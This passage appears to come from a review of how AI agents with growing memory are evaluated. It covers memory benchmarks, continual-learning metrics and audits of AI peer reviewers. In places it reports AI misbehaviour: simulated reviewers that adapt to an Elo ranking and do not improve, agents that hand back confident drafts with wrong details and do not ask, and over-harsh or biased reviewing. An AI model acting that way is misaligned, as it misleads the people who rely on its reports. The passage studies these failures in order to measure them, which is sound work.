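When Chen reduced the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Over four rounds of summarising, violations rose from zero to 78%. To prevent this, Chen keeps the rules outside the summarised text and reinserts them word for word after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

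Chen also checked whether this made agents too cautious, a check the harmful-code tests lacked. When asked to do similar things that the rules allowed, the agents completed 99% of requests, compared with 90% when the rule was simply part of the full context.

### Real sessions and unmeasured gains

In most of these experiments, researchers controlled what was in the agent's memory and ran the same test with and without it. They can therefore attribute the difference in results to the memory, especially where they removed one item and put it back. They can be much less certain how often ordinary work produces such memories, because researchers wrote many of the histories themselves and some chose the cases most likely to show harm.

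In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used real histories, collecting 57 long sessions with AI agents, mostly programming, from 29 volunteers. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation, asked the agent a question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, then discarded the copy. As a control, they replaced the real history with meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

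After real work, many models answered less like a cautious assistant and more readily stated personal preferences. In one long session tested on 23 models, 17 moved by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change seems to come from working on real tasks in general, not from anything the agent learned in a particular session.

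This differs from the growth that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found, but they measured violations with a stored history, while Ding and colleagues measured the tone of answers within a single session, which needn't affect accuracy. The size of the shift in tone also depended on the judge. Five judges from different model families disagreed even on whether the average shift across the 57 sessions was positive or negative.

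A publisher should take the first measurement before the agent has done any work. If the agent's behaviour changes within the first few papers and then stays level, measurements that begin at the end of the first month will show no change. The publisher should also recheck the results when the model changes. In Ding and colleagues' latest tests, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly moved.

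These studies also cover short periods compared with months of deployment. Chen's rules disappeared within a single session, and Shao and colleagues' longest run with a memory lasted 100 rounds. The 4,000-email streams cover more events, but the emails were fixed in advance, so the agent's actions could not change the work it received later.

Most of these studies set out to find harm, so they reveal little about learning. The rate q(n) counts probes on which memory causes a violation, but scores a probe as zero whether memory prevents a violation or makes no difference. Suppose memory causes 12 violations in 100 probes and prevents 20. The published rate would be 0.12 and might rise every month, even though the agent commits eight fewer violations than it would without memory. Reporting both counts would correct this without extra tests, because the researchers already have the agent's replies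 without memory.

A few results show how removing memory could hurt an agent's performance. Dabas and colleagues tried a filter meant to keep only the memories relevant to the task. It removed every biased memory in their own scenarios, where personal and professional matters were easy to separate. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the memories the agent needed and let through 10.3% of those it didn't. In Ding and colleagues' study, a history from the same task helped agents choose the right details for their next tool call, but when failed calls counted as zero, the gain was statistically significant for only one of three models.

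For each memory, *ConMem* (2026) creates one task where the memory should help, another where it should make no difference, and a third where using it would be a mistake because something has changed. Suppose the screening agent has noted that an economics journal requires a robustness check. The publisher could test this note on an economics paper that lacks the check, on a biology paper, and on an economics paper submitted after the journal dropped the requirement. A useful note should lead the agent to flag the first paper without affecting its verdict on the other two.

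## Benchmarks that follow an agent through many sessions

Tests like ConMem's check one stored memory at a time, while benchmarks that give an agent a long series of tasks measure the combined effect of everything it has stored. Machine-learning researchers worked out how to score such a series years before language-model agents kept notes.

### A grid of scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, consider a model that learns T tasks one after another. After each task, they test it on all of them. This produces a grid in which R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i. Two averages summarise the grid:

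backward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × the sum, over i from 1 to T − 1, of (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i})

forward transfer = (1 / (T − 1)) × the sum, over i from 2 to T, of (R_{i−1,i} − b_i)

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the score on each task just before the model trains on it with b_i, the score of an untrained model. A positive value means earlier tasks gave the model a head start.

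Suppose the screening agent works through a block of biology papers, then a block of economics papers, then a block of psychology papers. After each block, the publisher tests a frozen copy of the agent in all three fields. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts, invented for this example.

| Tested after | Biology | Economics | Psychology | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No papers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
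| Biology | 86 | 56 | 53 | 65 |
| Economics | 78 | 84 | 60 | 74 |
| Psychology | 66 | 88 | 89 | 81 |

The average rises at every test, but the agent has lost 20 of the 36 points it gained in biology. Backward transfer is ((66 − 86) + (88 − 84)) / 2 = −8, which shows the loss. Forward transfer is ((56 − 50) + (60 − 50)) / 2 = 8, so work in one field helped with the next.

Backward transfer is also an average, so a gain on one task can cancel out a loss on another. If the economics score had risen by 20 points during the psychology block, backward transfer would have been zero. In a 20-task run that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report in full, backward transfer was slightly positive, at 0.4 points, even though accuracy on the eighteenth task fell from 69.8% to 63.4% while the model learned the last two. A publisher should therefore read the whole grid.

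The formulas also assume that tasks arrive in blocks. A real screening agent receives papers from every field each week, so each row would cover a month, and the publisher would compare each month's results with those from the release test. Each cell should hold a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in threshold.

### Gains over an agent without memory

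A strong model may do well on the fortieth task because it was good at such tasks from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate this prior ability from learning. Its six tasks are fixing bugs in two code repositories, querying a database, estimating survival from a fictional disease, mapping radio channels, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. Each contains patterns that a model can't know from training but could discover by working on the task. For each task, two or three experts in the field checked that it was realistic and that experience should help.

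In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries left unused. After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column holds updated electronics prices while the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its old notes will read outdated prices.

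The researchers run each system with its accumulated experience and, as a memory-free control, on the same cases without it. The *gain* on case t is the difference in reward:

g_t = reward with memory − reward without memory

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum possible − average without)

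If the screening agent were right on 70% of papers without memory and 85% with it, its normalised gain would be 15/30, or 50%. An agent that rose from 40% to 55% would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The best result was 25.4%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 support this for only two of the three memory systems they tested with it. The full history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model edits and 8.6% for ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. The third system, Mem0, which extracts facts and looks them up later, gained 20.2%. In the medical task, no system learned the hidden structure, although experts had judged it learnable.

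Memory also hurt performance in the poker task, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands with a notepad, but about 317 without memory. In the sales task, the same model with a notepad had the largest gain of any system. Its average normalised gain over all six tasks was 18.2%, so the drop at poker isn't visible from the average alone. The same memory design can therefore help with one kind of work and do serious damage in another. The tasks were separate runs, so these results don't show that learning about sales made the agent worse at poker.

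Some of the harm came from the agent overreacting to the latest result. In one sales run, the agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York and forecast sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast that annual sales would grow from 321 to 580. A screening agent that rewrites its notes after every correction could swing between strict and lenient in the same way.

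Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first case after the environment changes, when the agent has only older experience to use. *Plasticity* is the gain on the cases that follow. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, which they attribute to information lost after each change. However, they weight each part by the number of cases in it. The poker task has 120 hands and five stages, so only five hands count towards stability. An agent that gained equally on every hand would get only about 4% of its gain from stability. The split is useful for comparing systems, but a low stability figure doesn't by itself mean that a system forgets.

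The published margins of error are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each system five times with memory but only once without it. The longest series has 120 cases, so the results can't show what happens to an agent after months of work.

### Gains within one long assignment

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, follows agents through 134 large assignments that each last at least 12 hours, including scientific analysis, software, formal proofs and games. An agent tests its work in its own workspace and submits versions to a hidden judge, which returns feedback. The benchmark also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results, so the agent can't learn from these scores.

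Averaged over all 134 tasks, the best score an agent has reached by hour t follows an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the level at which the curve flattens, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets how steeply it climbs. The curve accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in the average scores of five models. After 12 hours, the average scores out of 100 ranged from 31.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 51.3 for Claude Opus 4.8.

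A best-so-far score, like a running total of violations, can never fall. In one assignment, an agent running on GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions of an analysis of gravitational waves, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The best-so-far curve doesn't show how bad the other 197 were. That is reasonable for an engineer, who can keep the best version and discard the rest. It doesn't work for a publisher whose agent reviews papers, because good verdicts in March don't help an author whose sound paper the agent rejected in June.

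To reduce the influence of prior knowledge, *EdgeBench* compares models on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same, and measures how much each improves in two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025), and across the leading models, the improvement doubled about every three months. Prior knowledge could still affect these results, because a newer model might already know a better method that takes more than one attempt to get working.

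A rising best score can also come from luck, since an agent that keeps trying will occasionally do well. The researchers therefore compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to spend the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. Keeping its state helped the agent more than extra attempts did, by 6.9 points. But the continuous agent also kept the files it had written, so some of those points may reflect saved work rather than learning. A third group that kept the files but not the feedback history would help separate the two.

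### Four ways to lose a fact

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for detecting whether an agent gets worse over many sessions. A program plants facts in simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. For example, the user mentions a library membership number in an early session, and the numbers of twelve other people come up in later sessions. The user states every such fact within the first eight sessions. The conversations continue to session 50, and at ten checkpoints the researchers freeze the assistant's memory and ask the same questions, much as in the fixed-probe protocol.

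A program marks the answers against the known values, which avoids the errors that a judging model made in the email study. The questions also seem fair, because a strong model that could read the whole history answered 99% of them correctly, and an audit flagged 3.7% of them as ambiguous or otherwise faulty.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and measure each one separately:

- *Compression* means that the memory drops a detail when it writes or rewrites its notes. The measure is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50.
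- *Interference* means that the fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still there.
- *Revision* failures occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives an old version. The measure is the share of changed facts for which it does so.
- *Maintenance* losses follow a change that someone makes to the system, in this case replacing the model that writes the memory at session 30. The measure is the extra share of stored facts missing at session 50, compared with a paired run in which the model stayed the same.

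The table shows five of the ten memory systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6-luna. The interference figures are percentage points and the others are percentages of facts.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive RAG (keeps every exchange and searches them) | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS (sorts exchanges into pages, topics and a user profile) | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
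| Self-managed (a notebook the model edits) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize (one summary, rewritten after each session) | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating (the latest session plus a summary of the rest) | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

No system had the smallest loss on all four measures. Systems that kept everything lost no facts but often gave outdated values, because old versions stayed in the store beside the current one. Systems that rewrote their notes to fit a length limit gave fewer outdated values but lost facts that had never changed. The screening agent might apply a data-sharing rule that the publisher has since withdrawn if it had the first kind of memory, or lose a rule that is still in force if it had the second.

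The revision measure counts only outdated answers. If the memory has lost a value altogether and the agent answers "unknown", the measure doesn't count a failure, so an agent with a very poor memory can still have few revision failures.

Interference was also hard to notice from the answers. As similar entries accumulated, the search-based agent running on the older GPT-4o-mini increasingly gave someone else's value and rarely answered that it didn't know. Zhu and colleagues caution that their instruction to reply with only a name or number made "don't know" answers less likely.

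### What a better model repairs

A better model helped only with the steps that the model performed. The notebook lost 76% of facts with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with GPT-6-luna. But the search-based system lost 37 points to interference with either model, because even the better model never received the passages that the search missed. When the models could read the whole history, GPT-4o-mini answered only 8% of the factual questions correctly at session 50, while GPT-6-luna answered 94%. GPT-6-luna's score fits the good results for full histories in *Continual Learning Bench*. But fifty sessions take up only about 122,000 tokens, and a screening agent's decisions over several months could take up far more.

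Even with the full history, GPT-6-luna did poorly on questions that required combining information from many updates. After a fact had gone through 30 versions, the model gave the current value 83% of the time but correctly counted the versions only 6% of the time. A publisher that wants to know how many psychology papers its agent has flagged should count them from the logs rather than ask the agent.

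Upgrading the model that writes the memory can also destroy stored facts. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the writer of a Consolidating memory, 64% more of the stored facts were missing at the end than in the paired run without the upgrade. Haiku 5.5 kept fewer facts than the older model in this kind of memory, although it did better with several other designs. The paired run is needed because the memory would have lost some facts even without the upgrade.

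The maintenance results vary a lot between simulated histories. The 24% loss for Summarize has a standard deviation of 50 points over 18 histories, which gives a standard error of about 12 points, so the average is only just distinguishable from zero. Some losses were sudden. In one run, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five. A publisher could catch a deletion like this by logging the size of the memory after every update.

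### Finding the faulty step

A wrong answer can come from a bad note, a bad search or bad use of good information. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. The agent first works normally. In the second condition, perfect retrieval replaces its search, so it sees every relevant item in its own memory. In the third, it sees the relevant parts of the original conversations, so neither its notes nor its search can be at fault. Both replacements include the competing values as well as the right one, without saying which is which. The differences in accuracy give three errors:

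search error = accuracy with perfect retrieval − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with the original records − accuracy with perfect retrieval

use error = 100% − accuracy with the original records

If these accuracies were 60% normally, 75% with perfect retrieval and 95% with the original records, the agent's 40 points of error would split into 15 for search, 20 for writing and 5 for use. Zhu and colleagues treat such a split as a guide to what needs repair, not an exact account of causes.

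In one case, six of seven memory systems gave the same wrong answer about which bank a user's budgeting app worked with, naming the bank linked to another person's app. Three of them answered correctly with perfect retrieval, so they needed better search. The other three needed better notes, because theirs had dropped the link between the user's app and the right bank. They answered correctly only with the original records.

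A publisher could use the same method when its agent wrongly flags a qualitative psychology study for having a small sample. It would first show the agent its stored note about such studies. If the agent then passed the paper, the search had missed the note. Otherwise, the publisher would show the agent the original instruction. If the agent passed the paper at that point, the note was faulty. If it still flagged the paper, it had the right information and used it badly.

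AgingBench mainly tests whether an agent can recall a fact when asked directly, which overstates how reliable the agent is at work. When the researchers instead asked for a task that depended on the fact, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. When the agent failed, it usually still produced a finished-looking draft, with the wrong name or a placeholder. Only a minority of failed replies asked the user for the missing detail. Judging whether a paper's sample is large enough is even less like simple recall than these tasks are.

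### Adapting to users and resisting drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether a model can follow real changes in a user's opinions without inferring changes that didn't happen. It contains 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products, each with 10 to 50 sessions. After each session, human annotators scored the simulated user's position on several questions from −1 to +1, and the models tried to estimate it. In some sessions, the user changes position after seeing new evidence. Other sessions contain no new evidence, but the conversation could lead the model to push the user towards another view.

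*Belief revision accuracy* applies to the sessions with new evidence:

revision accuracy = 1 − (error in the model's new estimate) / (size of the user's change)

If a user moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and the model estimates 0.65, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. A model that leaves its estimate at 0.2 scores 0. A second measure, the *drift coherence score*, is meant to be near 1 when a model resists change that has no evidence behind it. These are the results when the models could also retrieve earlier sessions:

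| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that adapt strongly to users resist drift poorly, while models that hold to facts miss legitimate updates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this description, but among the other five models, those that score higher on one measure also score higher on the other. The table is therefore better evidence that two leading models of 2024 had different weaknesses than that every model must trade adaptation against stability.

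The formula for drift coherence is also doubtful, because it can reward a mistake and penalise a correct update. It measures how similar the direction in which the model's estimate moved is to the direction in which the user's true position moved, and subtracts that similarity from 1. If the user's position didn't move, the similarity is zero and the score is about 1, however far the model's estimate drifted. If the position moved slightly, a model that followed it accurately would get a low score.

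The benchmark also includes an *evidence sensitivity index*, which avoids this problem. It is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate moves noticeably, minus the share of no-evidence sessions in which it does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, so Claude's updates depended more on evidence. But the index would be zero both for a model that never updates and for one that updates in every session, so a publisher using a similar measure should report the two shares separately.

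### What each benchmark counts as success

An agent that never learns would score well if stability were the only measure. Myakala and colleagues illustrate this with a model that resists all change. It scores 0.94 for drift coherence but only 0.18 for revision accuracy, because it ignores even good evidence. In the same way, if the screening agent stopped updating its memory in January, its verdicts on a fixed set of papers would stay the same all year apart from chance variation. It would look stable even if it had wrongly flagged a quarter of sound psychology papers from the start.

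The benchmarks differ in how they would treat such an agent. The last column follows from how each measure works, not from an experiment.

| Measure | What counts as success | Result for an agent that stops updating early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward transfer | Later work doesn't lower scores on earlier tasks | About zero, which looks like a success |
| Gain over a memory-free run | The agent earns more than it would without memory | Only what its early experience is worth |
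| Best score so far | The agent produces a better result within the time limit | Stays near its early level |
| AgingBench losses | Facts remain in memory and the agent gives current values | Small losses, except for revision |
| BeliefShift scores | Estimates follow evidence and otherwise stay put | High drift coherence and low revision accuracy |

AgingBench's revision measure is important because only questions about facts that changed later would reveal that an agent had stopped writing to memory after session 8. The agent would already have every fact that never changes, and no later entries could crowd those facts out.

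None of these benchmarks measures both gains in an agent's judgement and new biases against particular groups of cases in the same run. *Continual Learning Bench* comes closest, because the gain it measures can be negative and researchers can follow it case by case. But its published totals average over fields, so they would hide a new bias in one field. BeliefShift scores both wanted and unwanted changes in the same conversations, but only changes in a model's estimate of someone's opinions. AgingBench doesn't measure whether the agent has become better at anything, and *EdgeBench* doesn't show declines from an earlier best.

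The database task could provide some of the missing evidence without a new benchmark. An agent that correctly learns to divide electronics prices by 100 might wrongly do the same to musical instruments, whose prices are already in dollars. Researchers could look for such errors by calculating the gain separately for each product group.

A benchmark for the screening agent could combine several of these designs. The agent would work through a long series of papers from three fields and learn from editors' feedback that economics papers need a robustness check. Halfway through, the publisher would drop that requirement. At each checkpoint, the evaluators would give 100 papers from each field, half of them flawed, to both a frozen copy of the agent and the model without memory, for a total of 600 verdicts. Useful learning would raise the hit rate for economics papers that lack the check, and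 that rate should fall after the rule changes. A new bias would appear as more false alarms in psychology or biology.

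## Audits of AI reviewers, field by field

Researchers have tested AI reviewers on real papers from several disciplines, but almost always at a single point in time. These audits suggest how a screening agent might treat different fields before it has stored any decisions, and which faults it would need to unlearn.

### How often AI criticisms are right

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Thirty-eight of the papers were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from agents running on three language models. The agents could read each manuscript with its supplements and code, and could make up to five criticisms.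 A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence, and also picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that are correct | Criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
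| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms more often concerned something important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The comparison is slightly uneven because the agents had to choose their five strongest points, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average, some of them probably minor.

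The human judgments used as the standard are also uncertain. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and disagreed about correctness in 14% of cases, about the same as GPT-5.2's error rate. A publisher with only one specialist per field could mistake that person's opinions for the agent's errors.

### Harshness before any learning

The scientists also commented on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of these comments into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was a lack of knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such details internal and aren't expected to publish them.

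Another 46 comments were about excessive or irrelevant demands, and 37 were about information that the AI reviewer called missing although the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the study included an equation to correct for it.

These counts reflect what experts chose to comment on, not how often each fault occurred, and the main results combine all the fields. Still, they suggest that a screening agent could flag too many faults in a field before it has learned anything. In its first week, for example, it might apply a general rule about sample size to qualitative psychology. An agent that remembers editors' corrections could learn the field's norms. A publisher that tested the agent from release would then see false alarms in psychology fall.

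Average scores are less useful for detecting whether an AI reviewer is harsh towards a field. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 3.2% of those it scored below. For "questionnaire", the figures were 1.8% and 5.3%. The model may be harsh towards fields that often use questionnaires, such as psychology, or the virus papers may have been better. Thelwall had no independent measure of the articles' quality, so we can't tell which from these scores.

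Comparing the two models avoids part of this problem. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. Both scored the same articles, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. At least one model must be biased, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Researchers can also keep the paper the same and change something that shouldn't affect its score. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prestige over merit* with ten papers from *PNAS*, four in the physical sciences, three in the biological sciences and three in the social sciences. They gave GPT-4o-mini each paper under 40 invented author names and four real universities, two of them prestigious. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five prompts, including one for an editor's quality score and one for a reviewer's recommendation. With some runs that named no author, this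 came to 402,500 answers.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. But the researchers ran 65 tests by field, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^65, or about 96%. So they applied the Holm correction, which ranks results by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/65, the next below 0.05/64, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all those with larger p-values are treated as not statistically significant.

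All three editor penalties remained significant after correction, but none of the effects of prestige on rejection within individual fields did. In another set of 40 tests, correction raised the p-value for a higher rejection rate among Black authors at prestigious universities from 0.027 to 0.914.

Even so, the differences between fields are unreliable. Thousands of runs precisely measure the model's response to a given paper, but each field had only three or four papers, so the larger penalty in the social sciences may be due to those particular papers. The study also measures bias against authors within a field, not whether the model is harsher on some fields than others.

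### Reviewers that agree with one another

A publisher might have a second AI model check the screening agent's verdicts, but this works poorly if both models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each one from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 20.9% of pairs when both reviewers were AI systems and in 3.4% when both were human.

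Part of this sixfold gap comes from review length, since longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives roughly 0.9 matches for each AI criticism (0.209 × 4.2) and 0.3 for each human one (0.034 × 8.8), which narrows the gap to about threefold. Some agreement is desirable, because two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, so adding more AI reviewers wouldn't fully replace the specialists.

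*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares the text of AI and human reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Baumann, Pei and colleagues converted the reviews into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. In a simulation with 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, and human reviews 0.811. Reviews of different papers scored 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for humans. The AI reviewers reused stock questions, and Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

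The difference was much smaller in 75,800 real reviews from the conference. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486 if a detector labeled them fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. In the simulation, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers to change their style but not their science, which raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points. If authors did this before submitting to the publisher, the screening agent might pass more papers even though neither the agent nor the science had improved.

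### Stricter verdicts without better judgement

An AI reviewer's strictness can change greatly when its vendor releases a new model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference decided on them. On a sample of up to 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82%, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 12%. Human reviewers of the same papers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share favoured for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions.

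The two versions still largely agreed about which papers were better: their rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that the newer one applied a stricter threshold, but the reviews also differed in content. After Guo had them rewritten in a neutral format, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those from Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another AI model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6, so the newer model's harshness didn't come mainly from inventing faults.

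These are separate models with no accumulated memory, not one agent that changed through use. But an upgrade of this kind during a study could hide any effect of memory. Researchers would need to keep the model version constant, which isn't always easy because providers update some models without changing their names, as Litvak (2026) notes in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*

The Elo simulation described in the first section, *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, does include reviewers that update a memory. Its six reviewer personas all run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and include an expert, a harsh critic and a bluffer who reads only part of the paper. Each of the 30 rounds covers two papers submitted to ICLR 2025. An AI area chair decides on each paper and ranks its three reviewers. The top reviewer gains 100 Elo points and the bottom one loses 100.

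The researchers compared three set-ups on 60 papers, 22 of which deserved acceptance according to the simulation's answer key. The published percentages fit the following counts.

| Who sees the Elo ratings | Good papers accepted, out of 22 | Weak papers accepted, out of 38 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 17 | 22 | 55% |
| The area chair | 19 | 17 | 67% |
| The area chair and the reviewers, who update their memory | 14 | 10 | 70% |

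When reviewers saw their ratings and updated their memory, accuracy rose by three points because the system became stricter and most of the papers were weak. It rejected seven more weak papers, but also five more good ones. It did not get better at telling good papers from weak ones, as its sensitivity went from about 1.2 to 1.0, a difference that chance could easily produce with 60 papers.

The reviewers mostly adapted to the ranking. When they could see their ratings, the critic and the bluffer regained some Elo points in later rounds. The researchers found that the reviewers had mainly changed their tone, selectivity and confidence, without consistently writing better reviews. Elo points couldn't have shown a general improvement, because the gains and losses for each paper add up to zero. The simulation was also short, with about 30 reviews per reviewer. The papers changed from round to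 round, so nobody can compare a reviewer's early and late verdicts on the same paper.

### The missing study

No published study seems to follow one AI reviewer over months as its memory grows. Kim and colleagues, Howell and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues, and Thelwall all tested reviewers at a single point in time, and Guo compares different models. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Reviewers*, gave AI reviewers a shared memory of past papers from different fields, but evaluated them against other systems on papers from ICLR 2024. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran a public reviewing tool for 13 weeks and collected 690 votes on its comments, but reported the votes in aggregate, which can't show whether the comments got better or worse.

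Researchers could study drift in AI reviewers by planting known flaws in papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI systems or settings. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All of them missed seven errors in which information had been deleted. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures, and no system flagged the omission. A study of drift needs flaws that the agent catches fairly often at release, because its detection rate can't fall for flaws it never catches.

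Planted flaws vary in difficulty and quality. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified only 39.1% of planted errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and their best system caught 71.6%. They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that two weren't errors and five were ambiguous.

Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured false alarms on sound papers, so an agent that over-policed psychology could score well on their tests. A study of the screening agent needs sound papers too, and could work as follows:

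1. Specialists in biology, economics and psychology each choose 50 sound manuscripts and make two flawed versions of each. In one version, the methods list twenty hypotheses and the results report only the one that worked. In the other, the groups that the authors compare already differed before the study began. A second specialist checks every version. This gives 450 test papers, and because the sound and flawed versions come from the same manuscripts, differences in topic and writing style cancel out.
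2. Researchers start eight copies of the agent from the same state and keep the model version fixed. Each copy screens 300 other papers a month for a year and gets corrections only on the papers it flags. Four copies often meet unreported hypotheses and rarely meet unequal groups, and the other four have the reverse. Every field has the same share of flawed papers.
3. At release and after each month, researchers give all 450 test papers to a frozen copy of each agent. They also test the model without memory, and with a neutral memory of the same length.

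The frozen copies would produce 46,800 verdicts over 13 rounds of testing. Litvak paid roughly $0.30 a paper to run GPT-5.5, and at that rate the verdicts would cost about $14,000. The monthly work, the controls and the specialists' time would cost extra.

The test manuscripts should be unpublished, because models recognise published ones. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 papers that had already been decided and accepted all of them, when about five acceptances were expected. Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts because GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of their ten papers.

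The invented results below show what the researchers would look for in psychology. "Frequent" and "rare" refer to how often a copy came across the flaw during its work, not how often the flaw appears in the test.

| Psychology papers | Frequent flaw caught | Rare flaw caught | Sound papers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| After a year, if the agent has learned | 85% | 72% | 15% |
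| After a year, if it over-polices psychology | 84% | 84% | 36% |
| After a year, if it has grown lax about the frequent flaw | 50% | 70% | 12% |

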